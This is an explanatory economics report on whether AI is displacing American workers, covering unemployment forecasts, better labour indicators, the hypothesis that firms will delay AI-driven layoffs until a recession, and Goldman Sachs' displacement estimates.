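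An ability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability. The scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely firms used it, so respondents had to judge adoption for themselves. Their median forecasts for the unemployment rate in 2030 were:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| AI experts | 4.6% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
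| General public | 4.2% | 4.5% | 5.4% |

The economists forecast the same unemployment rate for slow and moderate AI progress, and a rate only one percentage point higher for rapid progress. They were also very unsure about the rapid scenario. The median economist gave a 10 percent chance that unemployment would be below 3.5 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would be above 9.9 percent.

A rough calculation shows how little the unemployment rate would reveal. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. Suppose their forecasts follow bell curves, centred on 6 percent for rapid progress and 5 percent otherwise, with the spreads that Karger and colleagues report (standard deviations of 3.0 and 2.4 points). Someone who knew nothing about AI except the unemployment rate in 2030 should then update the 14 percent as follows:

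| Unemployment rate in 2030 | Chance that AI progress was rapid |
|---|---|
| 4% | 10% |
| 8% | 19% |
| 10% | 32% |

Even if unemployment reached 10 percent, rapid AI progress would be less likely than not. A recession alone can push unemployment that high, and rapid AI progress doesn't necessarily do so.

The economists expected rapid progress to affect participation more than unemployment. Their median forecast for the participation rate in 2030 was 61.5 percent with slow progress and 59.3 percent with rapid progress. In today's population, that difference amounts to about 6 million more people outside the labor force, whereas the forecasts imply only about 1.3 million more unemployed people. Many thought workers whose skills became obsolete would give up looking for jobs. Some also thought people might work less because AI had made them richer.

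Participation is a difficult signal to read, though, because ageing and new population estimates also move it.

The economists could be wrong. They were a small group, younger and more often European than the economists invited, although the researchers weighted the answers to correct for location and experience. The survey also ended before most of 2026's progress in AI. A separate panel answered similar questions in February and early March 2026, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. But more confidence in rapid progress wouldn't make unemployment a better indicator of it. Among the economists and AI experts combined, knowing whether progress would be rapid would have removed only 3.5 percent of the variance in forecasts of unemployment in 2030, because nearly all the uncertainty was about what would happen to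 jobs in a given scenario.

### Which indicators would be more useful?

Several other measures could show AI's effects earlier or more clearly:

| Indicator | What it could show | Is it available in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Worker flows | Whether people are losing jobs faster or finding them more slowly | Yes, monthly, but by AI exposure only in research |
| Hiring by AI exposure | Whether employers are avoiding new hires in work that AI can do | Only in research and private payroll data |
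| AI-assisted hours | How much of the country's work involves AI | Yes, from a survey of workers |
| Changes of activity within jobs | Whether AI is changing work before it removes jobs | Partly, from a yes-or-no survey question |
| Labour's share of income | Whether workers' pay is keeping up with output | Yes, quarterly |
| Firms' AI use linked to headcount | Whether firms employ fewer people after adopting AI | No |

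Worker flows are probably the most useful official statistic, because they show changes in hiring and layoffs that can cancel out in the unemployment rate. Money and Banking recommends a method by the economists Regis Barnichon and Andrew Figura, who combine these flows with job vacancies to distinguish a slump from a lasting change in the labour market. This method depends less on estimates of the natural rate of unemployment, which have often been wrong for years at a time.

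Hiring broken down by occupations' exposure to AI bears more directly on AI's effects, and researchers have found the clearest changes there so far. No government agency publishes this data regularly. An official series that used several exposure scores would make it harder for people to pick the score that supports the conclusion they prefer.

According to Money and Banking, AI-assisted hours and AI's share of electricity consumption are better guides than unemployment to which scenario is under way. But neither measures whether AI is displacing workers. If AI assisted a fifth of all work hours, employers could need fewer people, or the same people could be getting more done.

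The work within a job can also change a great deal before anyone loses that job, as Chopra (2026) argues in *AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our Metrics Have Not Caught Up*. Chopra, a doctoral student at MIT, compared American states using the Iceberg Index, which measures how far AI's abilities overlap with the skills people use at work. State unemployment rates, incomes and output each explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the index, which Chopra considers evidence that these statistics miss much of the overlap.

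The weak correlation between the index and state unemployment can't show that unemployment figures are missing something. The index measures what AI could do, and states have high or low unemployment for many reasons unrelated to AI. We would also expect a weak correlation if AI had not yet put many people out of work. Chopra is right that job titles and headcounts are late signals, but a better early signal would be a record of what people have stopped or started doing at work. The household survey's question about changed work activities comes close, but the answers don't show whether AI was the reason.

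**Labour's share of income** is the part of the economy's output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. According to Money and Banking, the economists in the Karger survey expected it to fall several points further by 2030 under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. It can reflect harm that the unemployment rate doesn't capture, such as lower pay for a translator who keeps working. But it also falls when profits jump for other reasons. If chipmakers earn large profits from the data-centre boom, labour's share can drop even though no worker has lost a task to AI.

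**Linked data on firms** would come closest to testing directly whether AI is displacing workers. According to Money and Banking, the Census Bureau already surveys 1.2 million businesses about AI, but linking their answers to headcount, prices and production would take a joint project with the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Danish researchers can already link some of this data, and they used it to find that employment fell at small firms that adopted AI early.

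Linked data alone would still not show AI's national effect on jobs, because firms that adopt AI can take customers, and therefore jobs, from their rivals. Researchers would need to track the adopting firms, their rivals and suppliers, and their customers' spending.

Money and Banking also proposes that the Fed say in advance what evidence would change its view of AI's progress, then report on that evidence on a fixed schedule. Otherwise, people can fit almost any jobs report to what they already believe. November's report, which showed few new jobs and low unemployment, could support the view that AI is replacing workers or that workers are scarce.

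## Will the job losses come with the next recession?

The United States hasn't had a recession since ChatGPT came out, so low unemployment may only mean that employers are waiting for one. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs wrote in October 2026 that disruption from automation "is limited when the overall economy is healthy but accelerates during cyclical slowdowns", as Lichtenberg reports. In past downturns, American employers cut many jobs that machines could do and never restored them. But other rich countries adopted similar technology without the same pattern, so technology may not have been the cause.

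### Why would a firm wait?

Suppose an insurer could use AI to run its claims department with two fewer people, saving $160,000 a year. Rewriting the procedures would take three months, during which the department would get a fifth less done. That would cost the insurer $240,000 in lost profit when business is good, but almost nothing in a slump, when a fifth of the staff's time is idle anyway.

If the managers expect a slump within a year, waiting makes sense, because they give up at most $160,000 in savings to avoid losing $240,000. If the slump is five years away, they give up $800,000 by waiting. Waiting makes even less sense if AI could replace ten people instead of two. The delay hypothesis is therefore most plausible when AI's savings are real but small compared with the trouble of reorganising.

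Layoffs also frighten the people who stay. In a boom the best of them can leave for a competitor, but in a recession few can, and managers can point to falling sales as a reason most staff will accept. Goldman's David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei cited a similar theory in 2025, that companies use recessions to streamline by laying off workers in their less productive areas. By the time demand returns, the insurer has learned to handle claims with fewer people, so it has no reason to rehire.

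Some firms cut jobs without waiting for a recession. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, boasted in May 2026 that it had laid off more than 20 percent of its employees while growing by 30 percent. According to Farrell's *AI Isn't Management. Try Explaining That to Matthew Prince* (2026), Prince expected this to become the norm within a year. Half a year later, the national layoff rate was still close to its historic low.

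### What happened in earlier recessions

Briggs tracked the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries, machine operators and mechanics. The share held steady while the economy grew and dropped during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. It never climbed back, which is more telling than the drops themselves because factories and offices lay people off in any recession.

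Economists call the long decline of these middle-skill jobs "job polarisation", because it leaves more of the workforce in high-skill and low-skill jobs. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, connect it to weak job growth after recent recessions. In the two years after a recession, American employment used to grow by a little over 5 percent. Since 1990 it has typically grown by just under 1 percent, even though output recovered.

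Jaimovich and Siu compared how routine and other occupations fared in recessions and recoveries. They found that essentially all the job losses in routine occupations happened in downturns, and that those jobs did not return afterward, which could account for the jobless recoveries in the whole economy.

Suppose, for example, that half of all jobs are routine. In the two years after a recession, routine employment falls another 3 percent and other employment grows 5 percent, so total employment grows only 1 percent. If routine employment had also grown 5 percent, the total would have too, and nobody would have called the recovery jobless.

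This shows which jobs were missing, but not why. A manufacturer that moved its assembly line abroad during the 2001 recession would produce the same pattern as one that bought robots. The dates also don't match perfectly. The routine share took one of its steps down in the early 1980s, but employment then rebounded strongly. Lichtenberg doesn't list a step down for the 1990 recession, which Jaimovich and Siu count as the first with a jobless recovery.

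### Did it happen in other countries?

Middle-skill jobs also declined in other rich countries as computers spread. If technology causes jobless recoveries, those countries should have had them too. Graetz and Michaels tested this in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), using data on 71 recessions in 17 countries, including the United States, between 1970 and 2011. They scored 28 industries by how much routine work each involved, then compared recoveries before and after 1985.

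The results for the United States agreed with Jaimovich and Siu. After 1985, in an industry whose work was one standard deviation more routine than average, hours in the first year of a recovery grew about 2 percentage points less, relative to other industries, than they had in earlier recoveries. Across all 17 countries, the difference was about 0.3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Industries whose work robots could do showed no new weakness, and middle-skill employment recovered no more slowly than before. The only hint of an effect was in industries that used a lot of computing and communications equipment, where hours grew more slowly in the first year of recovery but not in the second.

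Routine industries did lose more hours than others during the recessions themselves. But they also did before 1986, when far fewer firms had computers, so part of what looks like automation in a downturn may be the usual sensitivity of manufacturing and retail to weak demand.

For a forecast about the United States, the American result matters more than the average of 17 countries, and American institutions may explain it. Graetz and Michaels mention research suggesting that weaker unions have made it easier for American firms to replace workers in recessions. If that is right, the delay hypothesis could hold in the United States but not in much of Europe. They also mention a rival theory that longer unemployment benefits slowed the recoveries and technology played little part.

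Other American evidence supports the restructuring explanation. Hershbein and Kahn, whom Graetz and Michaels cite, found that employers raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more in places that the 2008 recession hit harder, and that these increases persisted. The US cross-industry result is less certain because the data start in 1978 and cover only a few recessions.

A recession also leaves firms with less money for new technology. In the data from all 17 countries, use of computing and communications equipment rose and fell with the economy. AI may be less affected, since a firm can rent it by the month, but the firm would still have to pay for the reorganisation.

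### Where Goldman's 9 percent comes from

Goldman's forecast that AI will displace about 15 million workers combines an assumption with a historical average. The bank assumes that AI will eventually raise labour productivity by 15 percent. The journalist 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, a Chinese-language summary of the October report, gives the historical part. Each 1 percent of productivity growth that came from new technology pushed an additional 0.5 to 0.6 percent of workers out of their jobs and reduced hiring by about 0.2 percent. Using the higher figure for job losses:

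displaced workers = 15 × 0.6 = 9 percent

effect of slower hiring = 15 × 0.2 = 3 percent

So 9 percent is the top of the range, and the lower figure would give 7.5 percent. Both results are proportional to the assumed productivity gain, so if AI raised productivity by 30 percent, the same method would give an estimate of 18 percent of workers displaced. Nobody knows, though, whether a relationship estimated from much smaller changes would still hold.

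In August 2025 Goldman's estimate was 6 to 7 percent, within a range of 3 to 14 percent. It rose to about 9 percent in June 2026. PYMNTS reports that the bank had previously counted unemployed people and now counted people leaving jobs. Someone who loses a job and finds another three weeks later adds one to the second count but hardly affects the first. The assumed 15 percent gain stayed the same, so better AI models weren't the reason for the increase. The wording has also changed. On a Goldman Sachs podcast in mid-2026, Briggs first spoke of workers being "reallocated to new positions", while the October report calls them displaced.

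The McKinsey Global Institute projects that a similar number of workers, 6 to 16 million, may need to switch occupations by 2035. Its measure is different because it excludes displaced workers who stay in the same occupation, such as an accountant who finds another accounting job.

### How much worse would a recession make it?

In the historical data, each 1 percent of productivity growth from technology raised the unemployment rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at its peak, and the effect faded after about two years. When unemployment was already rising, the effect was 0.1 to 0.2 points larger. The table applies those figures to two years of AI progress. The first row spreads Goldman's 15 percent gain evenly over a decade, and the second assumes that firms squeeze five years of gains into two. The results are percentage points of unemployment, on top of whatever the recession itself adds:

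| Productivity gain over two years | Healthy economy | Unemployment already rising |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.9 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| 7.5% | 2.3 to 3.0 | 3.0 to 4.5 |

If a recession only meant that each productivity gain raised unemployment more, it would add about half a percentage point to the unemployment rate. The greater risk is that firms would make many labor-saving changes at once. They seem to have done this before, since routine employment has fallen in steps.

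In a recession, employers can only make the changes that are ready to make. AI now saves 2.2 percent of work hours, which equals the work of 3.6 million people. If employers cut that many jobs over one year of a recession, an additional 300,000 people a month would lose their jobs. If those people took six months on average to find work, the unemployment rate would rise by about 1.1 percentage points.

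Even that is probably too much for a recession starting now. A team of ten that saves 2.2 percent of its time has freed less than a quarter of one job, which isn't enough for its manager to cut a position. The potential losses will grow as firms use AI more, so a recession in 2029 could be much worse for exposed workers than one in 2027. But to match Goldman's assumption, AI would have to raise productivity by about 1.5 percent a year, roughly four times the increase in hours saved over the past year.

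Goldman also studied 25 occupations that earlier technology had disrupted, including proofreaders, typists, travel agents and bank tellers. Their employment fell by an average of 25 percent in five years, and by nearly 60 percent for photo processors. They lost another 4 percent of their jobs for every percentage point that the national unemployment rate rose. Goldman chose these occupations because technology had hit them so hard, which makes them close to a worst case. Automation can't be responsible for the whole 4 percent, because other occupations lose jobs in recessions too.

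These occupations shrank mainly because more people left or lost their jobs. The annual rate of departures, which includes people who quit, rose in 19 of the 25, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The hiring rate fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. AI, by contrast, seems so far to have reduced hiring and hardly changed departures. Either the layoffs are still to come, as Goldman expects, or AI is affecting employment differently from the technologies that eliminated typists' jobs.

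### Other reasons for the calm

The political writer Richard Hanania argued in a November 2026 essay that firms keep people for reasons other than what they produce. The first of his eight reasons is that managers like having people to boss around, and another is that they want subordinates on their side in office politics. Lichtenberg reports that Hanania thinks "sticky norms" like these limit how efficient an economy can become.

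Hanania's argument could be true and a recession could still lead to layoffs. A manager can keep three unnecessary analysts while profits are high, but the owners may insist on cuts when the firm starts losing money. Managers presumably enjoyed having subordinates in 2007 too, yet many routine jobs disappeared in the recession that followed. The argument is an alternative to the delay hypothesis only if the norms still hold when firms are losing money.

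He also points out that the world economy grew by 2.9 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly less than in the 2010s. That counts against the view that AI has already transformed the economy, but it is weak evidence about a technology that few firms were using for most of those years.

A simpler explanation is that AI doesn't yet save enough labour for firms to have postponed many layoffs. On the same Goldman Sachs podcast, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expected net job losses of less than 2 to 4 percent within five years. He said that outside software engineering, large employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use applications built on AI models, so each worker has to write good instructions and catch the mistakes. His view is close to the "normal technology" view of AI.

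Acemoglu's colleague Neil Thompson compares AI's progress to a rising tide, which workers can see coming, rather than a wave that hits some of them suddenly. But even if AI improves gradually, several years of progress could affect workers all at once if firms reorganise only in recessions.

The most optimistic explanation is that new demand absorbs the workers AI displaces. Briggs believes this will happen in the long run. He said that technology created the new positions behind about 85 percent of American job growth over the past 80 years, and that job creation would have to speed up by only about 5 percent to absorb the workers he expects AI to displace.

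A recession would make it much harder for workers displaced by AI to find new jobs. If job creation fell by 10 percent for a year, there would be 3 million fewer new jobs, twice the number of people AI displaced. Households worried about losing their own jobs may also save the money they gain from cheaper AI-assisted services instead of spending it, which would weaken the demand that creates new work.

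In a downturn, these explanations have different implications, which the table infers from the arguments:

| Why layoffs are low now | Hiring and layoffs in a downturn | Productivity | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms are waiting for a recession | Layoffs jump in exposed jobs, and firms don't refill them when sales return | Rises during the slump or soon after | Recover well before employment |
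| Firms keep people for reasons other than output | Few layoffs if the norms hold, and exposed jobs fare no worse than others | Falls, because underused staff stay | Fall more than usual |
| AI saves little labour | An ordinary recession, with rehiring afterwards | Dips, then recovers with sales | Follow sales |
| New demand absorbs workers | Exposed jobs shrink, but other employers soon hire the people who held them | Rises | Hold up at firms that use AI well |

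Productivity and profits alone can't settle the question. Average output per worker can rise in a recession just because the least productive firms close. Mericle and Mei note that after the technology crash of 2000, productivity growth stayed high and output recovered before employment. The delay hypothesis predicts this pattern, but a firm that moved work abroad could also have produced more per American employee. The best evidence would be whether firms rehire for exposed jobs once their sales recover, which could take two years or more to see.

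### Has the downturn started?

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026 and payrolls were flat in November, but the economy didn't appear to be in recession. Unemployment was falling, layoffs remained low and employers were advertising more jobs. A flat month for payrolls is also less worrying than it used to be, because the labour force is growing so little. The delay hypothesis and its rivals all predict low layoffs at this stage.

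The hypothesis has had one mild test, when unemployment rose from 3.6 to 4.5 percent between November 2022 and November 2025. If firms were waiting for a weaker economy before replacing people with AI, some should have started then. But layoffs stayed low, and exposed workers mainly had more trouble finding new jobs. This is only slight evidence against the hypothesis, because sales didn't collapse and the AI of those years could do much less than today's.

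Goldman's November outlook forecasts 2.4 percent growth and no recession in 2027, with larger AI displacement after that. The bank therefore expects more displacement even without a recession, but thinks a recession would speed it up. If jobs exposed to AI are still holding up in 2029 after two more years of growth, that would be evidence against the forecast of larger losses, but it would not test whether a recession speeds them up.

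### What if AI causes the recession?

A collapse in AI investment could start the next recession, and would make it very hard to tell whether firms were replacing people with AI. Technology companies would lose funding and lay off programmers, who are among the workers most exposed to AI. Unemployment among programmers would therefore rise even if AI had replaced none of them.

Construction workers have little exposure to AI, but would lose their jobs if developers stopped building data centres. Suppose AI displacement adds 0.5 percentage points to unemployment among exposed workers, and the bust adds another point through layoffs at technology firms. If unemployment among less exposed workers rises by 1.5 points because construction has stopped, the usual comparison between the two groups shows no effect of AI. If it rises by only 0.5 points, the comparison shows an effect of one point,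 twice the true size.

The price of AI could also change. 赵 reports Goldman's estimate that customers would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications to produce the profits that investors seem to expect. If they spend less, AI companies might raise prices, which would make replacing people less attractive. Or bankrupt developers might sell their data centres cheaply, and the new owners could offer AI for less than it costs now. Firms would then be deciding whether to automate without knowing whether the cost would rise or fall.

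A recession that began with an oil shock or higher interest rates would be a somewhat cleaner test. After an AI bust, researchers would do better to leave out technology and construction firms and look at employers such as insurers, law firms and hospital billing offices. They could compare those that had adopted AI with similar ones that hadn't, and see which rehired when business picked up.
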